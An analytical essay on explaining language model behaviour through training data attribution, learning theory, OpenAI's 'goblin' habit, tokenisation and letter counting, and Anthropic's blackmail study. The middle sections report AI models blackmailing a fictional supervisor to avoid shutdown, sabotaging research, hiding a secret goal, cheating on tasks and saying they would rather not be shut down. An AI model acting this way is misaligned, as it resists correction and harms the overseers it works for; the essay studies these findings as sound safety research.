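Chance can easily hide the effect of data in a single retraining. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) retrained small models on many random subsets of their data, several times per subset. They then divided the variance from randomness in training by the variance from the choice of subset. For a typical test item, the ratio was 0.19 for BERT and 0.39 for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but 3.43 for an image classifier. The choice of data therefore accounted for only 1 ÷ (1 + 3.43), or about 23%, of the variance in a typical output of the image classifier. If retraining it once without a certain photograph changed its answer, the change might well have been due to chance and not to the missing photograph.

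Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, add that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing the whole data mixture are different changes, and that an estimate of the effect of one doesn't apply to the others. They also separate what data did in the past from what more of it would do now. For example, simple arithmetic problems might have been essential to a model's early progress, but more of them might not help it now.

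### Accuracy and cost

Researchers usually test attribution methods by retraining. They train a model on each of many random subsets of the training data, then check how well the summed influence scores of the examples in each subset predict the ranking of the models' outputs. A perfect method scores 1, and one with no predictive value scores about 0. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to GPT-2 after further training on Wikipedia text, using 400 retrained models and 50 test passages.

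| Method | What it works from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step of the training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | The run, divided into a few segments | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | One copy of the model, with H approximated | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | One copy of the model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

MAGIC, which predicted the results of retraining almost perfectly, calculates how a small change to each example's weight would have affected the outcome of the actual training run. This requires the intermediate states of training, which a developer must either store or recompute. In the original version, computation for a run of N steps grows in proportion to N log N. Quirke and colleagues added a version whose computation grows in proportion to N, but its storage grows with the square root of N instead of log N. People who have only a released model's final weights can't apply MAGIC to its pretraining.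 They have to use methods like the last two in the table, which predicted the results of retraining rather poorly.

Checking the methods by retraining takes too much compute for the largest models. Vary and colleagues got the same accuracy from the test with two to five times fewer retrainings, but hundreds of runs of a frontier model would still be impractical. *LoRIF* (2026) recommends a substitute that needs no retraining, and reports that it agrees closely with the standard score for all but one of the methods compared. *dattri-LLM* (2026) tests attribution on models with up to 7 billion weights by repeating a particular training run with one sequence left out at a time. For much larger models, the evidence that attribution works is indirect.

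Adding up scores for single examples can also miss effects that depend on several examples together. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) considers four groups of training data and an ability that appears only if the model has seen group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4. With all four present, removing any one group makes no difference, so each has an individual effect of zero. But removing groups 1 and 2 together eliminates the ability. The same difficulty arises in Mackie's example of a barn that lightning and a cigarette set alight at the same moment. Many web documents repeat one another, so a model's false belief could depend on a thousand posts together without depending on any one of them. Calculating each example's share exactly would require retraining on every possible subset of the data, and even 100 documents have more than 10³⁰ subsets.

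Attribution can still be useful. Quirke and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model on text about biosecurity and used the attribution method MAGIC to score every token. Retraining without the top-scoring 10% of tokens raised the model's loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%.

Matlin and colleagues describe a case that is more instructive because the first attempt went badly. Coalson and colleagues wanted to know why a small language model produced toxic text, and used EK-FAC to rank its training documents. Removing the top 10% cut toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half cut it by 33% but also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Documents could score highly because they were toxic, but also because they shared common function words with toxic text or contained a few odd tokens. Coalson and colleagues corrected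 for this and suppressed about 2% of tokens during training, together with their immediate neighbours. Toxicity then fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level.

An accurate list of influential documents may not explain much, because someone still has to work out which of their features matter. Matlin and colleagues cite work in which the most influential examples for a factual answer didn't state the fact. If Vogel is right that models extrapolate from other sea creatures, a search for the origin of the seahorse error might turn up posts about octopuses and no false claims.

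### One dataset, several solutions

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that even perfect attribution would not fully explain a model. Two networks, they argue, can do equally well on the same training data while computing their answers in essentially different ways, and may then behave differently in new situations.

Suppose a network learns to turn statements into questions from short examples like "The bird can sing" and "Can the bird sing?" Two rules fit these examples equally well. One moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the auxiliary of the main clause. But given "The bird that can sing is hungry", the first rule produces "Can the bird that sing is hungry?" and the second produces "Is the bird that can sing hungry?" If the training data never included such sentences, it can't explain why a network follows one rule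 rather than the other.

Real networks do diverge like this. Saphra describes a project in which her co-authors found that text classifiers trained with different random seeds fell into distinct clusters, which handled new kinds of text differently. This might have meant only that some runs were slower than others, so the team looked at copies of the models saved earlier in training. Some runs did move to the better cluster, but others settled more and more firmly in the worse one.

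Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also argue that training may favour a solution that fits the data less well. They rely on a result from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers models like neural networks. For a learner that weighs up all possible settings of its weights by Bayes's rule, the log-odds in favour of a simple but less accurate solution, compared with an accurate but complex one, are roughly

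C × log n − D × n

where n is the number of examples, D is how much lower the accurate solution's average loss is, and C is how much more complex it is on a particular measure. With invented values of C = 5 and D = 0.01, the simple solution is far ahead at 1,000 examples (34.5 − 10 = 24.5). By 10,000 examples it is far behind (46.1 − 100 = −53.9), and the switch comes at about 4,200. A company could therefore write training examples that only good behaviour fits perfectly, and still get a model that has learned a cruder substitute.

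This theorem is about Bayesian learners, and developers don't train networks by Bayesian learning. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this, but cite experiments on small transformers in which ordinary training moved from a simpler solution to a more complex one, as the theory would suggest. In that case the simpler solution generalised and the more complex one had memorised its examples, so the simpler solution isn't always the dangerous one.

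Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues still think the training data matters, because it shapes a network's internal structure, which determines how the network generalises. They object to going straight from the data to generalisation without studying that structure. One reply is that trial and error has worked well enough so far. They answer that engineers also built steam engines by trial and error, until higher pressures caused fatal accidents and they needed a theory of heat. Another reply is that a theory of neural networks may be too hard to find, which they concede is quite plausible.

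An explanation based only on training data is safest for behaviour that every good solution shares, such as writing "the bird is" and not "the bird are". Data can also explain why two models behave differently. Biderman and colleagues cite experiments in which changing the mix of simple and complex sentences determined whether models learned the grammatical rule or the shortcut. But when the data is consistent with both rules, the explanation has to include another factor, such as the random starting weights, the order of the examples or a bias in the architecture towards one kind of solution.

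The same difficulty affects influence functions. When a whole family of solutions fits equally well, the loss is flat between them, and H has no inverse. The formula also computes influence at one particular θ, so a document's score depends partly on the network that learned from it and can differ between two networks with the same training data.

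## Two developers trace odd behaviour to training

In spring 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of why their models had behaved oddly, OpenAI's about a harmless verbal habit and Anthropic's about blackmail. Both companies could examine rewards and training data that outsiders never see. Both attributed the behaviour to something in training, but neither described the computation inside the model that produced it.

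### The goblins

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the investigation. In November 2025, users were complaining that the model was overfamiliar, so the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. They found that ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175% more often than before GPT-5.1 came out, and "gremlin" 52% more often. Nobody was very alarmed, because the words were still rare.

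A few months later, GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more, and this time the mentions were clustered. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of the choices, "Nerdy", gave the model a standing instruction to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblins. Per response, goblins were therefore about

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

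times as frequent with Nerdy as without it.

OpenAI reasoned that a general fashion on the internet would have made the word appear more evenly across personalities. The comparison is sound, because every personality drew on the same web text. But the clustering doesn't by itself point to training, since the instruction might have been enough to make the model mention goblins, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may also ask more questions about fantasy games. OpenAI accepts that the instruction partly explains the quirk. It came to suspect training because goblins seemed to become more common with each new model.

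The investigators then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task, all produced by the model during reinforcement learning. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited, though OpenAI doesn't report how much higher.

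Even when the compared answers are to the same task, they can differ in more than the word "goblin". An answer that mentions a goblin is probably playful in other ways too, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness, just as Sober's toy selects green balls for their size. Replacing "goblin" with "nuisance" in the same answers and scoring them again would help check this, but OpenAI doesn't report such a test. Goblins would become more common whether the reward favoured the word or the playfulness. The difference matters for the repair, because a reward for playfulness in general might produce a new tic once engineers removed this one.

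The habit also appeared without the Nerdy instruction, although OpenAI had applied the reward only with that instruction. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. In a made-up example, if goblins went from 1 in 100 Nerdy answers to 10 in 100, they might have gone from 1 in 10,000 other answers to about 10 in 10,000. OpenAI infers that the habit transferred from one condition to the other. This is the most likely explanation, though some other part of training could have raised both rates.

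OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. The reward makes the tic more common in the model's answers, and developers then use some of those answers as examples to imitate in later training. When the company searched the examples it had used for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The loop may explain why GPT-5.5 still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause.

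GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March. That change removed a trigger without changing the model's weights, so it doesn't test whether the Nerdy reward caused the habit. OpenAI's instruction to GPT-5.5 in Codex to limit mentions of such creatures doesn't test this either. A proper test would train the same model again without the reward and with everything else unchanged. OpenAI has since removed the reward, but it also filtered creature words out of its training data, so if a later model doesn't mention goblins, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible.

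OpenAI's account doesn't explain why the model mentioned creatures rather than pirates, puns or wizards. The published part of the Nerdy instruction calls for playful language but doesn't mention creatures. Reward can strengthen only what a model already produces, so a few answers must have mentioned goblins beforehand, and something must have led the reward to favour them. Those first mentions probably came from pretraining, but OpenAI doesn't explain their origin or why they scored well.

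### When a habit leaves its prompt

OpenAI remarks that reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a habit will stay in the condition that produced it. It doesn't say when a habit will spread. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied that question in two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They taught the models four habits by imitation, one of which was to use the word "goblin" whatever the user asked. For each habit they trained separate copies under 15 different standing instructions, which made 120 models in all. They measured how closely a habit stuck to its instruction as

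narrowness = rate under the training instruction − average rate under other instructions

A goblin habit learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, but the same habit learned under some other instructions mostly stayed confined to them. Zhao and colleagues could partly predict how widely the habit would spread by measuring, before training, how far each instruction moved the model's activations from their state with no added instruction. The further the instruction moved them, the narrower the habit was, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama.

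They also changed this distance on purpose. They first trained a model to respond to ordinary web text under a playful instruction as it would without one, then taught it a habit under that instruction. The narrowness of the goblin habit fell from 61.9 percentage points to 51.3, and that of a sycophantic habit from 26.0 to 5.6. The extra training may have changed the model in other ways, but this is better evidence than the correlation.

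Zhao and colleagues' results make OpenAI's inference more credible by showing that a habit learned under one instruction can appear under others. They also fit the uneven distribution of goblins in ChatGPT, because in the small models too, a habit learned under a playful instruction appeared mostly under that instruction. The match isn't exact, since Zhao and colleagues taught the goblin habit with examples and OpenAI's model acquired it through reward. Still, their work adds a measurement, missing from OpenAI's account, that a developer could make before training to estimate how far a habit will spread.

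### The blackmail test

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* described a simulation, with fictional people and companies, in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a supervisor to prevent its own shutdown. In one version, an AI whose assigned goal is to serve American interests reads a company's emails and learns that an employee called Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the AI. Models from other developers behaved in similar ways. Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of trials, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

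*Teaching Claude Why*, a longer technical post by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), describes three initial hypotheses about the cause. Training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless might have encouraged the behaviour by accident. Training in other skills might have had a bad side effect. Or the safety training might have had gaps, so that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues now think the gaps are largely responsible. The safety training for Claude 4 consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, whereas the AI in the blackmail test was working with tools and could send emails.

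Anthropic made a stronger claim on X, where it said it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as Leistner reported in *Anthropic says 'evil AI' stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts*. Anthropic also said in the same message that post-training had made the behaviour neither worse nor better, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The Next Web (2026) wrote that a pattern from the stories had matched the test and "fired". Craver would call "fired" a filler term, since it sounds like a mechanism without describing one.

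Pretraining text includes crime reports, office emails, court records and thousands of novels in which one person blackmails another. Claude could have learned to blackmail from any of these, so evidence that the behaviour came from pretraining doesn't show that it came from text portraying AI as evil. The technical post makes a more cautious claim than the message on X, saying that the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction.

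The broader claim has decent evidence behind it. When Anthropic put a smaller model through a reduced version of its safety training, the rate of misbehaviour fell only slightly and then levelled off, so the behaviour predated that training. Kutasov and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on several versions of a small model and found that all of them, including the unimproved one, behaved better as training went on. They take this as evidence against both hypotheses they reject.

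The experiment is evidence against the idea that safety training was rewarding blackmail. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that training in other skills was to blame, because it used only tasks aimed at harmlessness. A model might become more ruthless after months of rewards for finishing difficult coding tasks, and this experiment could not have detected that.

In a test where an AI had the chance to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often if the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude", though the rate was still quite high with "Claude". Changing a name is a clean intervention, and the result suggests that safety training had attached good behaviour partly to a character called Claude and less to AIs in general. But it doesn't show what the model drew on when it played an AI with another name.

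Kutasov and colleagues then tried to change the model's predictions of how AIs behave. They trained a pretrained model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Language models wrote the stories, without instructions to write about blackmail or similar temptations. After some general chat training, this model misbehaved significantly less than one that was not trained on the stories. A much larger collection, combining documents about the constitution with stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the advantage of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

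### The characters in the training text

Anthropic's diagnosis depends on a view that Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out in *The Persona Selection Model*. They hold that a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, because it can't predict dialogue or stories well without modelling the people in them. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. To predict the effect of training a model to give a particular answer to a prompt, they recommend asking what sort of character would give that answer, and expecting the Assistant to become more like that character.

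Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had named this danger "self-fulfilling misalignment" in 2025. His hypothesis is that text predicting that AIs will have bad goals makes models trained on it more likely to have them. Turner wanted developers to test this and, if necessary, change their training data, but he was not asking people to stop writing about the risks. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes him calling the idea still "pretty hypothetical".

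The neatest evidence that fictional AIs can influence a real one comes from an experiment with Claude Opus 4. Researchers wrote the start of the model's private reasoning, an unfinished sentence about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips". An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI risk, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged that goal. Writing about AI is the obvious explanation for why the model chose paperclips and not, say, umbrellas.

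Other examples suggest that models also imitate human characters. A Claude model running vending machines promised to deliver a customer's order in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Stories about murderous computers don't explain why it would claim to wear clothes. The persona selection model therefore supports the claim that blackmail came from pretraining, but it leaves open whether Claude was behaving like a fictional AI or like a human under threat.

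The persona selection model also risks explaining too much. If Claude blackmails Kyle, someone can say that it took on the character of a villain, and if it accepts the shutdown, that it took on the character of a loyal assistant. The idea is more informative when it rules something out. For instance, models trained to write insecure code have gone on to express a desire to harm people. If a character who adds flaws to code unasked is probably malicious, while one who does so on request is merely obliging, this effect should be weaker when the training prompts ask for insecure code, and experiments have found that it is. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how fully the persona selection model explains AI behaviour.

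### Remedies and causes

A sprinkler puts out a fire whatever started it. In the same way, the finding that good stories reduce blackmail doesn't establish that bad stories caused it. Kutasov and colleagues' experiment compared

P(blackmail | do(add stories about good AIs)) with P(blackmail)

while the claim on X needs a comparison between

P(blackmail | do(remove text about evil AIs)) and P(blackmail)

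Anthropic's results show how little a remedy can reveal about a cause, because several very different remedies worked. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios resembling the tests, using answers in which the AI declined to misbehave. Its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also discussed the AI's values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with about 85 million tokens of such answers, it fell to about 1%. They then got the same improvement from 3 million tokens of chats in which Claude advises people about their own ethical dilemmas. The success of these chats is a poor reason to conclude that Claude 4 blackmailed people because it had seen too few of them in training.

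The forum essay *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* objects to the claim on X. It uses "hyperstition" to mean the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps to bring such AI into existence. The essay accepts that pretraining influences behaviour, but offers two other explanations that fit Anthropic's data just as well.

One explanation is that the model was completing a contrived story. The scenario is full of Chekhov's guns, details a writer includes only because they will matter later. For example, an affair turns up in the emails of the person who is about to wipe the AI, which sets up blackmail. The model's training data also included many stories about humans blackmailing each other, and it may have been playing the part of a disgruntled employee. The other explanation is that reinforcement learning had given the model a weak drive for power, and its knowledge of the world indicated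 that blackmail would serve that drive. In both cases, training on many stories about admirable AIs could have overwhelmed the original cause.

AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* gives some support to the idea that reward is to blame. The forecasting group thinks pretraining accounts for less than half of the influence on a model's values. It points out that Claude seems to share its developer's interest in animal welfare, which most internet text does not, and that sycophancy usually comes from what post-training rewarded. The group expects training on difficult tasks to make models care about success and treat rules as obstacles. It also describes an Anthropic experiment in which fake documents saying that Claude often cheats on its tasks made Claude cheat more. Most of the post-training applied afterwards, even when simple, removed nearly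 all of the effect.

That last finding need not conflict with Kutasov and colleagues' report that the effects of good documents survive reinforcement learning. Post-training pushes a model towards good behaviour, so we should expect it to wear away the effects of bad documents and preserve those of good ones.

Some commenters under *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* defended Anthropic. One pointed out that the essay had made the same mistake in reverse. It stressed that teaching the model to reason about dilemmas worked better than training it on good stories, as if that were evidence against stories as the cause. But bad text in pretraining could have produced the blackmail even if post-training is the most effective way to stop it. The same commenter argued that the experiment with stories is real evidence, because it shows that what a model learns from ordinary documents can affect its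 behaviour even after standard post-training. Others thought it reasonable for a company to mention its best guess about the cause, since that guess affects what to try next. If faulty rewards were the cause, for example, the simplest fix would be to find and remove them.

The defenders are right that Anthropic has evidence that pretraining influenced the model's behaviour. But training on good stories should reduce blackmail whether the model had been imitating fictional AIs or human blackmailers, so the result hardly favours either account. The essay's author concedes that the data is compatible with Anthropic's belief, but objects that compatibility is not enough to justify announcing that belief. The objection seems correct about the claim on X, but less so about the technical post.

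Some independent evidence suggests that human characters in training text affect how a model behaves. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that AI assistants absorbed traits from human characters in stories, and absorbed more from characters who resembled them more. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues used influence functions to look for the training text behind a model's statement that it would rather not be shut down. The most influential passage involved an AI named after HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The second most influential was about a man dying of thirst in front of a snake.

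To help separate the two accounts, researchers could give a model the same emails but make the main character a human employee whom Kyle is about to dismiss. If the character blackmailed Kyle just as often, the model would not need ideas about evil AI to produce the behaviour. A more expensive test would train one model without stories of rebellious AIs and another without stories of human blackmail, and put both in Claude's position.

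The argument is partly about blame. The essay's author worries that the claim on X shifts responsibility to novelists and to people who warn about AI, and says that if such text really were dangerous, the company that chose to train on it would be at fault. The stories and Anthropic's decision to train on them could both be among the causes of the blackmail, like the drought and the lack of food reserves in the famine example, but calling the stories "the original source" treats the decision as background.

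### Pretraining with and without writing about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing Turner's hypothesis directly. They compared four language models with 6.9 billion weights each, pretrained on at least 550 billion tokens. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, they used a blocklist to remove most writing about AI, which took out about 9% of the data, and replaced it with repeats of other documents. The remaining two learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents about AIs facing high-stakes decisions. The AIs chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

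The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles and similar sources. The other 1,503 came from textbooks, and Tice and colleagues generated no documents for them, so that they could see whether any effect carried over. Before post-training, the models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

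| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked its answers at random would score 50%, so the ordinary model had only a slight preference for the aligned action. Adding documents about misaligned AIs removed that preference but made no difference on the textbook questions. This is fairly weak support for the idea that stories about bad AIs produce bad AIs, although ordinary web text may already contain so many such stories that another 1% adds little.

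Removing real text about AI is closer to what Turner's hypothesis describes, and the effect was larger, at 14 and 18 percentage points. But the filter removed neutral and favourable writing about AI as well as sinister writing. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model may have lacked information about the considerations that make a harmful action attractive. Their result therefore shows that writing about AI affected these models, but it does not isolate the effect of portraying AI as evil.

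Adding good examples had by far the largest effect, and this effect carried over to the textbook questions. The documents often described an AI that considers the misaligned action and rejects it, so they showed the AI's reasons as well as its good behaviour.

Each pretraining run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a chip used for training AI, so Tice and colleagues couldn't repeat the runs with different random seeds. Their error bars reflect variation across eight prompt wordings, not across training runs. A difference of 6 points, such as 45% versus 51%, might disappear in a second run, but a fall from 45% to 9% is much less likely to be due to chance.

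They then gave all four models the same post-training. With a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the one trained on documents about aligned AIs did so 9% of the time. But the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AIs chose it less often than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a bad tendency may be easier for post-training to correct when earlier training has made it more distinct. Adding documents about misaligned AIs only near the end of pretraining did cause a lasting increase in misaligned choices. The amount of sinister text is therefore not enough to reliably predict a finished model's behaviour without knowing when the text was used and what training followed.

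The experiment makes Anthropic's claim about evil AI more plausible but doesn't confirm it. The models were far smaller than Claude, they answered multiple-choice questions without using tools, and nobody removed the stories about human blackmailers.

### What each explanation can answer

The Nerdy reward is a good explanation of why ChatGPT mentioned goblins so much more with one personality than with the others. It specifies a single reward, the condition in which OpenAI applied it and the words that it favoured, so an engineer knows what to change. However, it lacks the decisive test, a second training run without the reward. Tice and colleagues did change the training text and observe the effect, but "writing about AI" covers film plots, news reports and technical papers, and their filtering doesn't show a developer which of these mattered.

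Anthropic's explanation is most useful for questions that the claim on X doesn't address, such as why Claude 4 blackmailed people in simulations with tools but behaved well in ordinary chats. Its training text featured evil computers in both cases, so they don't explain the difference, but the lack of tools in its safety training might. Kutasov and colleagues tested this idea by adding tool descriptions and more varied standing instructions to chats used in reinforcement learning. The model never needed the tools, and the users' requests stayed the same. Even so, its behaviour in tests like the blackmail scenario improved faster, by a small but significant amount.

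The same goes for the difference between generations. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail in this test entirely. The internet hasn't run out of stories about evil AI in the meantime, and what the company did change was its training. (Haiku 4.5 had practised on similar scenarios, so its perfect score means less than those of later models.)

Stories about evil AI might still explain why Claude blackmailed Kyle rather than pleading with him or doing nothing. They might also help explain why models from several companies did the same, because those companies train on much of the same web text. But the companies may also have all done their safety training mostly in chats, and human blackmailers appear in all their training data too.

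## Explaining behaviour by architecture, tokens and objective

OpenAI traced the goblins to one reward, and Anthropic traced the blackmail to one kind of text. Other explanations rely on features that nearly all language models share, such as reading tokens, using attention, or learning to match the probabilities of a huge body of text. A shared feature can't explain why one model behaves differently from another, but it can explain a lot if it makes any other behaviour impossible.

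### Ruling out the alternatives

The philosopher Marc Lange calls this explanation by constraint. In his best-known example, a mother fails to share 23 whole strawberries equally among three children because 23 isn't divisible by 3. The details of how she handed them out don't matter, since no way of doing it would have worked. Lange holds that constraints like this are necessary in a stronger sense than ordinary causal laws.

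Sober's equilibrium explanations also omit the details, but they rely on a causal process. His main case is R. A. Fisher's account of why many species have about as many males as females. Suppose a generation of 40 males and 60 females has 120 offspring. Each offspring has one father and one mother, so the males average 3 offspring and the females 2. Parents who tend to have sons will therefore have more grandchildren, and males will become more common. If females are rarer, parents who tend to have daughters have the advantage. The numbers stay nearly equal only because natural selection keeps correcting them, whereas no causal process is needed to keep 23 from being divisible by 3.

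Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, applies Lange's idea to a theorem about fairness. Suppose a program predicts who carries a disease that is more common in women than in men. We might want it to flag the same proportion of women and men, to catch the same proportion of carriers in each group, and to clear the same proportion of healthy people in each. Let *c* be the proportion of carriers it catches and *h* the proportion of healthy people it clears, and suppose both are the same for women and men. In a group where a proportion *b* are carriers, it flags

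*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *h*)

of the people, so the difference between the two groups is

(*b*₁ − *b*₂) × (*c* + *h* − 1)

This is zero only if the disease is equally common in both groups or the program does no better than guessing. No choice of network or training data can change this. The theorem fully explains why a useful program fails at least one of the three standards, but not why a particular program fails one standard rather than another.

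Buijsman thinks that even ordinary explanations of a model's outputs are non-causal, because the model is a mathematical object that a computer merely implements. This makes little practical difference, since Buijsman accepts that changing a model's data or input meets Woodward's conditions for an intervention, except the requirement that the relations be causal.

Räz has examined a less clear-cut case, which Buijsman also discusses. Large networks have enough weights to memorise their training data, yet they often do well on new data. According to the information bottleneck theory, any predictor faces a trade-off between compressing its input and predicting accurately, and networks get close to the best possible trade-off because they discard irrelevant detail late in training. The trade-off is a constraint on any predictor, but the claim about networks is about what training does and could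 be false. In 2018, Andrew Saxe and colleagues reported networks that did well on new data without this late compression.

A design feature explains a behaviour as a constraint if every system with that feature would show the behaviour, whatever its weights and data. If only some of these systems would show it, the feature permits the behaviour but doesn't fully explain it.

### Counting the r's in "strawberry"

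Chatbots that could write essays became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) gives the popular explanation, that the model "never actually saw" the word as a sequence of letters. Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text into a new token, until the vocabulary is full. GPT-4o's tokeniser splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry", so the network receives three numbers. To answer correctly, it must have learned that these tokens contain zero, one and two r's, and must add those counts.

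The number for "berry" doesn't indicate its spelling. People also rarely write about which letters a common word contains, because any reader can see them, as Cosma, Rușeti and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Strawberry Problem*. Models still learn some spelling. In *What do tokens know about their characters*, Kaushal and Mahowald (2022) trained classifiers to tell whether a token contains a given letter from its embedding, the list of numbers that a network stores for that token. The classifiers worked well, and generally better on larger models. Kaushal and Mahowald think models learn spelling partly because some letters are more common in certain parts of speech, and partly because tokenisers cut related strings in different ways. Tokens hide letters, but models can still learn them, so tokenisation isn't a constraint in Lange's sense.

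It could still be the main reason for the miscounting. Experiments on this seem to disagree, but they varied different things.

Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, asked GPT-4o mini to count letters in random strings of a's and b's. The tokeniser merges neighbouring letters in a plain string, but gives each letter its own token if the letters are in quotation marks and separated by commas. For strings of 10 to 20 letters, the quoted format raised the model's accuracy at counting a's from 45.7% to 96.8% when it reasoned step by step, but only from 30.1% to 50.7% when it had to answer at once. The punctuation may also have helped in other ways, for instance by making the string look like a list.

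Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, made several models read ordinary words one letter at a time. The models did no better, and sometimes worse, so Xu and Ma rejected tokenisation as the cause. But these models had been trained on words split into the usual tokens, so words split into letters were unfamiliar input. Changing the tokens after training is a different intervention from training a model on letters.

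Other researchers looked at which words models get wrong when counting letters. Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, tested eight models on 10,000 words. GPT-4o's errors correlated at 0.50 with the number of repeated letters but only 0.19 with the number of tokens. Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, also found that tokenisation had little to do with counting errors. However, when asked where in a word a letter occurs, models did worse if the token containing it was longer. Every model in both studies reads tokens, so neither study can show how well a model would count if it read letters. The architecture scored zero bits in the slang example for the same reason.

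Further training can greatly reduce a model's letter-counting errors without changing its tokeniser. In *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o further on 7,790 words labelled with their number of r's. On a different set of 7,790 words, its failure rate fell from 15.25% to 0.74%. The training also reduced failures in counting m's from 11.77% to 1.60%, but it barely helped with a's.

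The best-controlled comparison is by Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Bolmo*. They converted a version of Olmo 3 with about 7 billion weights to read bytes, the units in which computers store text (an ordinary English letter takes one byte). About 0.04% of the new training data consisted of exercises in spelling and editing words. They also trained the original model, with its usual tokeniser, on the same data. The scores are from a test made up mainly of similar exercises on other words.

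| Model | Input | Trained on the new data | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Tokens | No | 56.9 |
| Olmo 3, trained further | Tokens | Yes | 72.9 |
| Bolmo | Bytes | Yes | 78.6 |

Further training added 16 points, and converting the model to read bytes added about 6 more. The conversion also added layers, so the switch from tokens may not account for all 6. Reading bytes doesn't by itself guarantee a high score. Three earlier byte-reading models scored between 50.8 and 54.2, slightly below the original Olmo 3, although they also differed from it in size and training.

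Tokens seem to affect how soon a network learns about letters. Cosma and colleagues trained small networks on artificial tasks such as reversing words and removing letters. The ability to handle letters appeared suddenly and late in training, and larger vocabularies delayed it further. When they added a component that gave the network the letters in each token, the ability appeared early regardless of vocabulary size. *StochasTok* reports that varying how the tokeniser splits the same text during pretraining also helps models learn spelling.

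*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that by November 2025, leading models answered the original strawberry question correctly. ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini still made mistakes on variations, such as a made-up word or "strawberry" with an extra r. The paper also presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on the original question. Its examples are a few chosen screenshots, so they don't show how often these models failed, and newer models may do better.

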